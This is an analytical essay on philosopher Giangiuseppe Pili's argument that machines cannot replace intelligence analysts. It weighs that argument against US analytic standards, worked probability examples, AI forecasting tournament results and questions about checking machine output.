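# Giangiuseppe Pili on the limits of automating judgement in intelligence analysis

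## Pili's question and the work of an intelligence analyst

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning collected information into assessments that help a decision-maker act under uncertainty. Governments and some large companies employ analysts to do it. Giangiuseppe Pili, a philosopher who teaches intelligence analysis at James Madison University in Virginia, argues that machines cannot take over the judgement at the centre of this work. His main statement of the case is *Why HAL 9000 Is Not the Future of Intelligence Analysis*, a journal article published in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. HAL 9000 is the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that says it is incapable of error and later kills most of its spaceship's crew.

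Pili came to the subject from philosophy. He took his doctorate in Milan in 2017, according to James Madison University. Its subject was logic and the theory of knowledge applied to political institutions, according to *Dr Giangiuseppe Pili*, a staff profile from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. When he wrote the HAL article, he belonged to the Intelligence Lab at the University of Calabria. He was a research fellow at RUSI from 2021 to 2023 and worked there on open-source intelligence, which draws on material anyone may obtain, such as commercial satellite pictures. The NATO Defence College credits him with leading or helping to write open-source reports including *Ghost Ship* (2023). Much of his own work as an analyst came after the article.

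In his academic writing, Pili mostly asks what kind of knowledge intelligence is. In 2019 he published *Toward a Philosophical Definition of Intelligence* and *Is a chess player an intelligence analyst?*, whose abstract acknowledges that computers have beaten the world chess champion since 1997. In *Deciphering intelligence analysis*, Pili (2022) argued that the profession has the wrong name because analysts spend more effort putting information together than taking problems apart.

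### From collected reports to a briefing

Intelligence agencies keep much of their analysts' daily work secret. The fullest public description is probably the National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019), which a committee of US scholars and former officials based on its members' experience, public meetings and published research. An invented case shows how the tasks listed in that description fit together.

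A foreign minister wants to know whether a neighbouring state's army will cross a disputed river in the next sixty days. The analyst who covers that army already keeps a list of open questions about it and has asked the collecting agencies to watch for bridging equipment. By Monday, four items are on file. Satellite images show pontoon bridges on lorries twenty kilometres from the river. In an intercepted phone call, an officer complains that his commander has stopped all leave. A human source reports hearing from a cousin in the defence ministry that the president has approved a "limited operation". The state newspaper has announced a river-crossing exercise that ends on the 20th.

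The analyst nearly misses the phone call because the agency that intercepted it filed it under troop welfare. The National Academies note that analysts often sort the many reports they receive by title. This goes wrong when the originator has misdescribed a report's contents.

Then the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each item. The images show where the bridges are but not what they are for. Only the cousin's story directly concerns their purpose, and it is the weakest of the four items because it is second-hand, comes from a person whose motives the analyst does not know, and is suspiciously close to what the ministry was hoping to find. Flight records make the story slightly more credible by showing that a general whom the source had named flew to the capital on the day of the supposed meeting, but they do not show what anyone discussed there.

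Intentions are harder still to judge. The National Academies borrow a distinction from the scholars Gregory Treverton and Wilhelm Agrell between a puzzle, which has an answer the analyst may not know, and a mystery, whose answer depends on future events. The position of the bridges was a puzzle, but how the president will use them is a mystery because the president may not have decided. The analyst therefore sets out rival explanations: a real exercise, a bluff to win concessions at the next round of talks, or preparation for an attack. Field hospitals and stocks of blood near the front would point to an attack. Nobody has reported any, but cloud has covered the army's rear area for nine days, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence against an attack than it would be after a clear week.

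The analyst concludes that a bluff best explains the evidence and writes, "An attack within sixty days is unlikely." In a separate sentence, the analyst adds, "We have low confidence in this judgement, because our only report on the president's intentions is second-hand and our images of the rear area are out of date." The analyst also lists what would change the assessment, starting with field hospitals.

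At the briefing, the minister asks what the neighbouring country would do if she moved two brigades to the river. Treverton and Agrell call this kind of question a complexity, in which many actors respond to changing circumstances and repeat no established pattern. The analyst answers as well as anyone can in conversation, and the minister then decides whether to move the brigades.

### Likelihood and confidence

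The word "unlikely" in that draft has a fixed meaning in the United States. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, defines it in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts who express a probability to use one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same seven probability ranges.

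| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops short of 0 and 100, so it has no term for certainty. It describes the probability of the event, in this case that the army crosses the river.

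A confidence level describes how well supported a judgement is. Under the directive it may rest on the logic and evidence behind an assessment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI attaches no percentages to it. Suppose a second analyst has a trusted source in the president's office and this morning's images of the rear area, and also concludes "unlikely". The two assessments give the same likelihood with very different confidence, so the minister has reason to treat them differently. One new report could change the first analyst's judgement to "likely", while the second analyst's would take more to overturn. With only the first assessment, the minister might pay for more collection before she moves anyone.

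ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. For example, a hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may think that an attack is very unlikely, which is a different claim.

The flawed US estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which preceded the 2003 war, contained confidence language that its writers did not explain, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require the agencies to evaluate how well their products express uncertainty. The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

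A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used ODNI's scale, and objects that it makes analysts draw overly fine distinctions, in steps of five percentage points. This overstates the scale's precision, because only the two outermost bands are that narrow, and "likely" and "unlikely" each span twenty-five points. The writer also reports that analysts often use "likely" and "unlikely" without percentages. Both words are on ODNI's list, but a reader cannot tell whether an analyst who uses them loosely has the bands in mind.

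### Will there be analysts?

Much of what the invented analyst did looks like work a machine could do, and machines have done some of it, such as searching the files, for years. Pili first asks whether intelligence analysis will exist in the future at all. He answers that it will, because policymakers, the officials who receive assessments and decide what to do, will need it to pursue their policies. He treats it as close to a social law that somebody performs the intelligence function wherever an institution tries to control and expand beyond its limits. He extends the point to business, with Standard Oil as his example. He generalizes quickly, but few would dispute his conclusion.

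He then asks whether intelligence *analysts* will exist, and the easy answer no longer works. If the analyst is the cause of the analysis, removing the analyst removes the analysis, unless something else, perhaps a machine, can produce it. Pili holds that the intelligence process exists to give a human customer a particular informational product, and that the focus is on that customer, "not on who or what performs the intelligence process". The minister in the example needs a sound assessment, regardless of who or what produces it.

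Pili makes the threat seem greater by stressing how much analysis depends on data. He writes that without old and new data collection, little of it would remain besides the methods. The new machines also run on data, so they are strongest where analysis needs data most.

Pili concedes that if a machine replaced the analyst and was about as reliable and accurate as the human mind, or even more efficient, "not much" would be left to the analyst. He later explains that accuracy concerns the result, while reliability concerns how the machine achieved it. A run of correct forecasts would therefore not be enough, because the machine would also have to reach its answers in a dependable way.

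The concession makes a large part of Pili's case conditional on facts about machines. He claims that machines fall short, chiefly because they cannot combine information into something new. He does not claim that analysis is human by definition, or that analysts deserve their jobs whatever a machine can do. Some of his other reasons, such as the need for a human check on any machine, could hold even if the machine were very accurate. He does not specify how to judge whether a machine is "comparable to the human mind". The phrase could refer to a new recruit or to the best specialist on the subject, and to forecasting an attack or to spotting a planted source. It cannot mean perfection. Pili quotes with approval the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who holds that there is no way to ensure the "right" answer, so a machine that must match people need not be infallible either.

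### Why "efficient smart machines"

Pili avoids the term "artificial intelligence" where he can. He finds it vague and all-inclusive, and thinks that it, like "machine learning" and "deep learning", excites the imagination. Since nothing yet compares with a human mind, he prefers the term "efficient smart machines" (ESMs), which describes what the technology does. An ESM is a mechanism that solves problems well within a limited domain. Pili considers it useless to ask whether an ESM is intelligent. He quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who says the app on his phone does not need to be intelligent to play chess better than he does.

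The name also lets Pili avoid two attitudes that he regards as extreme. Triumphalists treat computer output as nearly infallible, like human reasoning without the human flaws. The disenchanted see computers as little more than toys for adults, though sometimes frightening ones. Pili instead compares ESMs with engines, which work efficiently when they get the proper fuel in appropriate conditions.

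Pili describes an ESM as a machine that follows rigid rules, accepts a specific set of inputs and stays within its domain or domains. It is deterministic, so its nature is "entirely fixed and predictable" to anyone who looks at its rules and inputs. It needs data of a precise type, whether people supply the data or the machine generates them, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. People also have to house the machine in a controlled environment, protect it and repair it, and Pili later writes that machines will go on needing "doctors and nurses".

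Some of these are observations about the computers of 2021 and some are closer to stipulations, which affects what Pili can prove with them. If an ESM has a fixed domain by definition, then no ESM can follow a problem out of its domain, but this doesn't show whether engineers can build another kind of machine that could. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise and draft assessments, fits only part of the description. It depends on data and on much human upkeep, as Pili expects, but it fits poorly with the limited domain and the predictability. A single model could translate the state newspaper, summarise the phone call and draft the minister's briefing. The arithmetic inside an LLM follows fixed rules, but the software usually picks each next word partly at random, and even its developers cannot tell from the rules what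 it will answer.

### Pili after ChatGPT

Pili has commented on ChatGPT at least once, in a post on Scuola Filosofica, the philosophy blog he founded in 2009. The post, *Defining Intelligence as a Cognitive Capacity*, answers a reader who had proposed a definition of intelligence as a mental ability. It is undated, but its position in the blog's archive suggests late 2023 or, more probably, 2024. It follows posts on events and publications of October 2023 and comes just before the announcement of a new editor, in which Pili gives the blog's age as fifteen years.

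By Pili's own definition, a system is intelligent if it solves a given problem through a capacity that causes the result, rather than by chance. An analyst who tosses a coin and happens to be right about the river has therefore solved the problem without showing intelligence. But even a pocket calculator meets this definition, because its circuits cause it to give the right sum.

By this standard Pili is ready to call some machines intelligent, "maybe". He includes ChatGPT "in some capacity" and considers AlphaZero a more convincing case. He is more willing to use the word than in 2021, when he thought the question useless and coined a term to avoid it. His substantive view has changed less. He repeats that such systems need vast memory, good hardware and plenty of information, while a human makes do with much less. He writes that he has not yet seen a machine with general intelligence, and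 that he will salute one if he does. He also refers the reader back to his article on the future of intelligence analysis as a partial but good account of the subject, which suggests he has not given up the position he took there.

The method nevertheless changes. The 2021 article derives several limits from what machines are, but in the reply Pili calls the definition of intelligence more an empirical problem than a theoretical one and proposes to wait and see what machines do. Applying that approach to the analyst's job would mean testing how well a machine does it.

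He does not seem to have run or discussed such a test. The reply is the only post under Scuola Filosofica's artificial-intelligence tag that mentions ChatGPT, and Pili's later posts there are about language, logic, human action and Beethoven. He does not appear to have published a later article on LLMs. His argument about analysts therefore predates the systems that now pose the greatest challenge to it, and we can only infer whether and how he would revise it for them.

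## Why Pili thinks machines cannot judge intentions and unique events

Pili's central objection to the machine analyst is that it cannot produce anything new. Pili writes that efficient smart machines cannot "synthesize and integrate information in a human-like way", and he does not expect this to change soon. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. A machine can only draw out what its data and rules already contain.
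2. Intelligence analysis has to add something that the collected information does not contain.
3. Therefore a machine cannot do intelligence analysis.

Pili's claim about machines rests on a distinction from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant called a judgement analytic if the concept of its subject already contains what is being claimed about it. "All bodies are extended" is analytic because taking up space is part of what "body" means. "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic because weight is not part of that concept, so the judgement adds something. Pili considers everything a machine produces analytic. He says machines clarify knowledge we already have. Although he calls this work important, he describes its products as "logically trivial", meaning that they follow from the inputs.

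For the claim about analysis, Pili draws on the intelligence scholar Michael Kreuzer, who complained in 2015 that the working definition of intelligence analysis, as a process of creating and delivering intelligence, better describes synthesis. Kreuzer added that in practice the term covers both analysis and synthesis. Pili went further in *Deciphering intelligence analysis*, where he called synthesis the goal of analysts' work because they mostly give structure to data from the senses and from indirect sources. In the HAL article, he moves from this conclusion about the profession to a claim about what machines cannot do.

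The river case from the previous section supports him on this point. None of the four items on file contains the claim that the president is bluffing. The analyst who concludes that a bluff best explains them has added a claim that could be false even if all four are true.

The claim about machines is flawed because programs that learn from examples also go beyond them. Suppose a program is trained on a thousand correctly labelled pieces by Bach and Beethoven, then attributes a new piece to Bach. The labels do not imply this answer, since they could all be right and the answer still wrong, so by Kant's test the judgement is synthetic. Pili uses the same composers to argue that if a database stores Bach's music under Beethoven's name, the machine will repeat the mistake, and a music expert should check it. That is a good reason for checking, but it does not show that a machine can only restate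 its database.

Pili could answer that the program's output still follows from its rules and inputs. That is true in the sense that someone with the code and enough time could work out what it will print. But the same would be true of an analyst's brain if brains obey fixed physical laws. Pili avoids this by calling the human mind "indeterminist", but doesn't explain how indeterminism would help anyone combine four reports into a sound conclusion. The words "in a human-like way" are also a weak point, because Pili holds that the customer matters, not who or what does the work.

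### What the Riemann proof does to the argument

Even in mathematics, where conclusions follow from what went in and the case for calling machine output trivial should be strongest, a machine can help find something nobody knew. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded the announcement the next day. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct. If the hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics, it already did in 1859, but nobody knew that until the proof was found 167 years later.

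Alpöge guided part of the work, so someone might credit the human with whatever was new in it. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, allowed no human help. In October it gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. Thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymized answers and found that the best system had solved nine.

Kant counted mathematics as synthetic because he thought that the concept of adding seven and five does not contain the number twelve. If Pili follows him, machines have already produced synthetic knowledge. If Pili instead treats mathematics as analytic, then an analytic result can be exactly what a customer was missing. In intelligence, too, if the flight records had shown the general in the air during the supposed meeting, they would have disproved that part of the source's story by logic alone, and an analyst with hundreds of reports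 to read might easily have missed the contradiction.

These results do not show that a machine can judge a president's intentions. A computer can check a proof that starts from agreed axioms, but the analyst at the river has doubtful premises and cannot check the conclusion until the sixty days are up. Pili has a separate argument about that kind of judgement.

### Free will and the single case

Pili starts his argument with a claim by William Odom, a former director of the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Odom wrote in 2008 that free will "in the behavior of adversaries cannot be predicted". Pili adds that understanding people is different from calculating the path of a missile, because we cannot use the laws of physics to predict what a person will do or how a war will end.

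Taken literally, Odom's point rules out human forecasters too. An analyst can no more know a choice the president has not yet made than a computer can, and Odom called intelligence a gamble, like war. People's free choices also still follow some patterns. Pili relies on one when he infers from history, by what he calls a "classic inductive rule", that expanding institutions will go on needing intelligence. Odom's point favours analysts over machines only if analysts have some way of judging free agents that machines lack.

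Pili draws on the economist Ludwig von Mises, who separated two meanings of probability in *Human Action* (1949). Class probability is the known frequency of an outcome in a class of similar events. A fire insurer may know that two houses in a thousand burn down each year without knowing which two. Case probability concerns a single event when we know only some of the factors that decide it. In the passage Pili quotes, Mises says that we may know what people want and how they plan to get it, and still misjudge these factors or overlook others. Mises calls this way of reasoning "understanding" and assigns it to the historical sciences.

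From this Pili concludes that machines may be better than analysts at calculating the chances of an event but cannot outperform them at understanding reality. A frequency only makes explicit what is known about the class, so he regards it as another analytic result. He thinks machines cannot predict the future when it does not follow a natural regularity.

Ellison (2026) makes a similar point about current tools in *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, a guide for analysts. Ellison notes that many intelligence questions concern things that are unprecedented, or so tied to one time and place that they are in effect unique, and that there may then be too little data to justify using AI. Ellison also warns that AI estimates are more accurate for the average of a sample than for any one case in it. This describes a statistical model fitted to a table of past cases very well, but it is less clear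 that it describes an LLM that reads this week's reports about one particular army.

Using Mises to support Pili's argument also creates a problem, because Mises denied that anyone can put a number on case probability. If he was right, the percentages in the US scale make no sense for most of the judgements that human analysts attach them to.

### An invasion forecast, step by step

A hypothetical calculation shows how an analyst might combine the two kinds of probability. Suppose the analyst finds twenty past build-ups on disputed borders, four of which led to invasion. That gives a starting probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. A satellite then photographs field hospitals near the front, and the analyst judges that such hospitals are three times as likely before an invasion as before an exercise or a bluff.

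Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, or three chances in seven, about 43 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer. If hospitals appeared before three of the four invasions and during four of the sixteen other build-ups, then three of the seven build-ups with hospitals ended in invasion.

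The arithmetic is class probability, and a pocket calculator can do it. But the analyst had to decide which past cases resemble this one, whether a brief raid counts as an invasion, and how much the hospitals mean. Other reasonable choices give other answers:

| Past build-ups counted | Starting probability | Ratio for the hospitals | Result | Term on the US scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, with 4 invasions | 20% | 2 | 33% | unlikely |
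| All 20, with 4 invasions | 20% | 3 | 43% | unlikely |
| All 20, with 4 invasions | 20% | 5 | 56% | likely |
| Only this state's 5, with 2 invasions | 40% | 3 | 67% | likely |

So Pili is right that a frequency does not settle a single case. He adds that if we understand probability subjectively, "or maybe in the Bayes' formulation", this is an even stronger indication that only an analyst can arrive at it. The example shows that somebody has to supply the class and the ratio because the formula does not provide them, but it does not show that this has to be an analyst. An LLM can propose a set of comparable cases and a ratio and give reasons for both, and we would need experiments to find out whether its proposals are any good.

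One experiment gives Pili some support. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a paper on geopolitical forecasting, cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that models typically revised their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently when new evidence arrived. An overcautious forecaster might move from 20 to 30 per cent when the evidence warrants 43 per cent. Psychologists reported the same excessive caution in human subjects in the 1960s, so this weakness in the models of that time does not set them apart from people.

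### Adapting to change and grasping meaning

Pili also argues that a machine cannot reprogram itself when its environment changes or it makes a serious error. He cites former world chess champion Garry Kasparov's point that even AlphaZero needs thousands of games to improve after a single mistake. A human analyst who learns that a trusted source was lying can rethink the whole file within a day.

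An LLM can do something similar without retraining, because it can take account of new text that a user or a search tool supplies. But its parameters don't normally change, so it starts the next session without the correction unless somebody stores it and supplies it again. Pili's claim is therefore out of date for a single piece of work, though still partly true over a career.

Pili's other claim is that machines are far from mastering language "in an active sense", since they handle only its mechanical features and do not grasp meaning or truth. This no longer describes their performance accurately. The forecaster Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters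 for another. Philosophers still dispute whether any of this involves grasping meaning, but the practical issue for an agency is whether a lack of understanding leads to errors.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, ran about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, as if they had not fully understood the concept. The minister's question about moving two brigades to the river is also conditional. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions but expected it to improve gradually.

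### AI against expert forecasters

If machines could not judge case probability, they should do badly against experts at forecasting single events. Until mid-2025, they did. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a recurring tournament that compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional human forecasters. According to Metaculus's report on the spring 2026 round, both teams put probabilities on the same 99 questions, which would resolve between January and May, and the organizers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. No model could have been trained on the outcomes, because they lay in the future. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* describes such prior exposure as a persistent problem in tests on past events.

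Wilson (2026) gives the scores for six seasons in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

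The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). Individual professionals took the top four places on the combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. In the separate Metaculus Cup, an AI won a season for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). While that season was still under way, De Neufville compared such cups to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

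ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers similar evidence. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events, which is close to what Mises meant by case probability. The institute warns, however, that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

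Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasts, objects to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. It complains that the questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is not the sort of problem decision-makers bring to it. It also suspects that the leading systems may be copying market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts almost perfectly matched the prices it had been given. The suspicion is reasonable, but the human benchmark has a similar weakness. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the ForecastBench data, Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster, including the superforecaster median, had significantly beaten the market price it was given.

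None of these scores is for geopolitics alone. Metaculus mixes geopolitical questions with others on car deliveries, health and sport, and breaks its spring results down by question format rather than subject. The scores are therefore evidence about single events in general, and only indirectly about presidents and armies. Even so, they are strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot predict any event that lacks a natural regularity.

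In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best LLMs could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than he had supposed. He argues that people often rely on such judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. His work for Preseen gives him an interest in this conclusion. If he is right, a unique event can often be broken into parts that are not unique, and what Mises called class probability applies to single cases much more than Pili allows.

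### Surprise, deception and secrets

Pili's argument suggests some replies to these results, the first of which concerns rare events. A tournament averages scores over many questions, and on most of them little changes. Metaculus tells its own bots in their instructions that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. But governments pay for intelligence largely because of the exceptions, and a bot that missed the one invasion among 99 questions could still score as well as the professionals.

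The Riemann proof is an exception that forecasters missed. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems before the end of the year. Events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander describes a repeated failure to foresee the speed of AI progress. The human experts failed in the same way as the machines, so the rarity of exceptions explains why intelligence is difficult but does not show that analysts are better at it.

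Pili's case is stronger when governments deceive. A government that is bluffing can send field hospitals to the front because it knows that foreign analysts look for them. If hospitals accompanied twelve of the sixteen build-ups that came to nothing, as well as three of the four invasions, they would be equally common in both groups, so the ratio would fall from 3 to 1 and the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. Anyone who took the ratio from the past behaviour of less cunning states would be badly misled. Avoiding this mistake requires thinking about what the president wants the analyst to believe, and the tournament scores do not measure that skill separately. They do not show that machines lack it either, and human analysts have fallen for staged evidence many times.

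The advantage that de Neufville describes is weaker when intentions are secret. An AI can get through public documents faster than a human, but that helps little when only the president and two advisers know the deciding fact. If an agency gave a machine its intercepts and source reports, the machine and the analyst would have the same limited evidence. Pili's idea that people understand other people from the inside is most likely to matter here. To test whether it does, an agency would have to give both the same secret reports on questions that are still open, and score their answers once the outcomes were known.

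## Weighing sources, checking machines and advising policymakers

Even a machine that forecast as well as the best humans would go wrong if someone corrupted its data. More computing power would not correct the error in Pili's example of the music database that files Bach under Beethoven, because nothing in the data contradicts the label. Pili wants an expert to check the answer. In intelligence, this would be a trained analyst with access to "different materials and rules of inference" from the machine's. Without that separate access, the check would be worthless, because an expert who had learned both composers from the same database would repeat the mistake.

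The example depends on the error being systematic. If only one Bach cantata in the database were under the wrong name, a program trained on the whole collection might well flag it, because the cantata resembles the other Bach pieces. The phone call filed under troop welfare in the river case was an isolated error. An LLM that read every intercept in full would not depend on the title. The FBI already uses AI to evaluate incoming tips and make sure they are accurately identified, according to the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024).

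Planted reports are harder to catch. The neighbouring state's security service might control the human source whose cousin works in the defence ministry. It could have let him pass on true but minor items for a year, so that the agency's database grades him as reliable and gives each new report the same grade. A machine that weights reports by grade would then trust his story about a "limited operation" too much. The matching flight records would add to that misplaced trust if the service sent the general to the capital to create them. To expose the source, someone needs evidence from outside the file, such as a counterintelligence report that the same service has used this method before. A machine could use that report too, but agencies show such material to very few people and might not give it to the machine.

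People also accept bad labels from others. The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq based its claims about mobile biological-weapons laboratories largely on the account of a defector code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

On the open web, false claims are planted by publishing them in volume. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that the Pravda Network, a pro-Russian group of websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread 207 false claims, or more than 17,000 articles per claim. AI models then picked up some of these claims. Anyone who counts the articles without tracing them will mistake one publisher's repetition for overwhelming corroboration. The intelligence scholar Robert Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries.

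LLMs can identify a source more easily than the reasons to believe it. Santa Clara University's *Detecting journalistic sourcing at scale* describes a test of 13 models on 646 source attributions from 43 news articles, which trained students had annotated. All the models did well at recording a source's name, title and type, but much worse at picking out the justification for using the source. The best score on that task was 56 per cent, according to the university's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026). The test covers what journalists wrote about their sources, so it is only indirect evidence of how well LLMs would assess spies.

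An analyst also has to reassess a source's credibility as reports come in. Chandrasekaran and Zaroukian note that studies from 2024 found LLMs generally poor at reasoning about data that build up over time. They suspect that the experimenters' prompts may have contributed to these results by leading the models to use only the latest item.

### Who checks the checker?

Pili then supposes that machines could do every analytic task, including the synthesis. We would still have to check the accuracy of the result and the reliability of the method, because he does not consider blind trust rational. If a second machine does the checking, a third must check the second, and so on without end. Nobody can build infinitely many machines, so we must either trust some machine blindly or have humans check the machines' results and operations.

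This argument proves too much, because if every checker needs a checker, so does the human who checks the machine, and so does her supervisor, without end. Agencies do use several layers of review. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which urges managers to automate parts of the workflow, gives the review process as an example of work with "a heavy amount of human redundancy". But agencies stop after a few rounds, when another reader would probably find too little to justify the delay, and they could do the same with machines. Trust in a person or a program isn't blind if it rests on a record of tested performance.

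How much another check helps depends on whether the checkers miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their failures are independent, the second misses a tenth of what got past the first, so 1 per cent of errors get past both. But the second check adds nothing if they always miss the same errors, and 10 per cent still get through.

Real machines probably fall in between. Suppose that all machines of a certain kind miss the same four errors in every hundred, because they learned from the same poisoned web pages, and that each independently misses one in sixteen of the other ninety-six. Each machine still misses ten errors in every hundred.

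| Checkers | Errors that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| One machine | 10% |
| Two machines with independent failures | 1% |
| Two machines that fail on the same errors | 10% |
| Two machines with the shared blind spot | 4.4% |
| Ten machines with the shared blind spot | 4.0% |
| One machine and a human who independently misses 20% | 2% |

The last row still supports much of Pili's conclusion. A human who misses twice as many errors as a machine can be a more useful second checker than nine more machines. The benefit comes from the human's independence, though, and a machine from another developer, with different training data and separate files, might be independent too.

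Having a human review the machine's output does not guarantee good judgement. An analyst who reads only the machine's summary of sixty reports cannot notice that it left out the important one. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, warns that people examine results less critically when they match expectations, even though such results may come from chance, a flawed method or deliberate falsification. If everyone in a ministry expects an adversary to be bluffing and the machine's output supports that view, the human check is likely to be weak, which is what a government planning a real attack would want.

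### Turing's warning and the example of chess

Pili cites the mathematician Alan Turing in support. He credits Turing with warning about the dangers of not checking machines' results, and with being the first to state clearly that we cannot trust machines without access to their procedures. He also says Turing thought the right process was partly mechanical and partly human.

These views are hard to find in the paper he cites. Turing (1950) does say that machines can be wrong. He separates errors of functioning, in which a machine departs from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine may work as designed but still produce a falsehood. The machine in the Bach example makes an error of conclusion, and Turing expects any machine that generalizes from experience to make some. He adds that people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one.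 But he does not infer that humans must check such machines. He predicts that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and treats this as a normal feature of the method. That describes an LLM better than Pili's "entirely fixed and predictable" mechanism does.

Turing also rejects the objection that a machine can never do anything really new or take us by surprise, which is close to Pili's claim about synthesis. He argues that people who say this assume a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it, and so they undervalue the work of deducing them.

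Pili uses chess as an example of a field in which humans check the machines, but players now mostly use the machines to find their own mistakes. When a grandmaster and a leading chess program disagree about a move, the program is nearly always right. Pili cites Garry Kasparov's editorial *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018) for the claim that AlphaZero needs thousands of games to correct a mistake, but the claim does not appear there. Kasparov wrote that real competition between humans and machines ended for good soon after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and that machines "can be the experts, not merely expert tools". He partly supports Pili by adding that even in chess an AI will sometimes fail to detect exceptions to its rules, so people and machines should combine their strengths.

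Chess offers a way to stop the regress without a human expert. Against Stockfish, the top traditional program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Nobody had to understand the moves to see which program was better, because the rules determine who wins. Forecasting tournaments use outcomes in the same way, but in intelligence, outcomes often arrive late and are hard to interpret. If the minister moves two brigades to the river after a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have worked. Pili would have done better to stress this difference from chess, since it makes machine analysts, like human ones, harder to test.

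### Deciding who is an enemy

Pili also argues that intelligence is "politically laden" and therefore intrinsically human. By "political" he means the evaluation of who counts as an opponent or enemy, not politicization, in which officials bend an assessment to suit a policy. He writes that there are no enemies in nature, and he thinks rigid rules cannot capture the needs, values and goals that define a policy.

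For this he cites his earlier article, *Intelligence and Social Epistemology* (2019), which gives the primary goal of intelligence as knowledge and foreknowledge of an enemy's intentions and behaviour. On that definition, somebody must decide who the enemy is before an agency can begin. The same article treats intelligence as a social activity and draws on social epistemology, which studies how organizations and societies form beliefs and knowledge. This is in some tension with the claim that intelligence is intrinsically human, because if an agency can know something as a group, machines could presumably contribute to that knowledge.

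Pili conflates what machines cannot do with what they should not do. His argument is weak as a claim about ability, because an LLM could read a government's treaties, speeches and strategy papers and work out, without a rigid rule, which states the government treats as opponents. But choosing the opponents is a matter of authority. A minister answers to a parliament and to voters, while neither a program nor the company that built it has such a mandate. This reason for leaving the choice to a minister would hold however much machines improved.

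But the argument gives little reason to prefer a human analyst, who has no mandate either. US tradecraft standards require assessments to be independent of political considerations. If the minister decides who the opponent is and the analyst estimates what that opponent will do, a machine could make that estimate from the same instruction.

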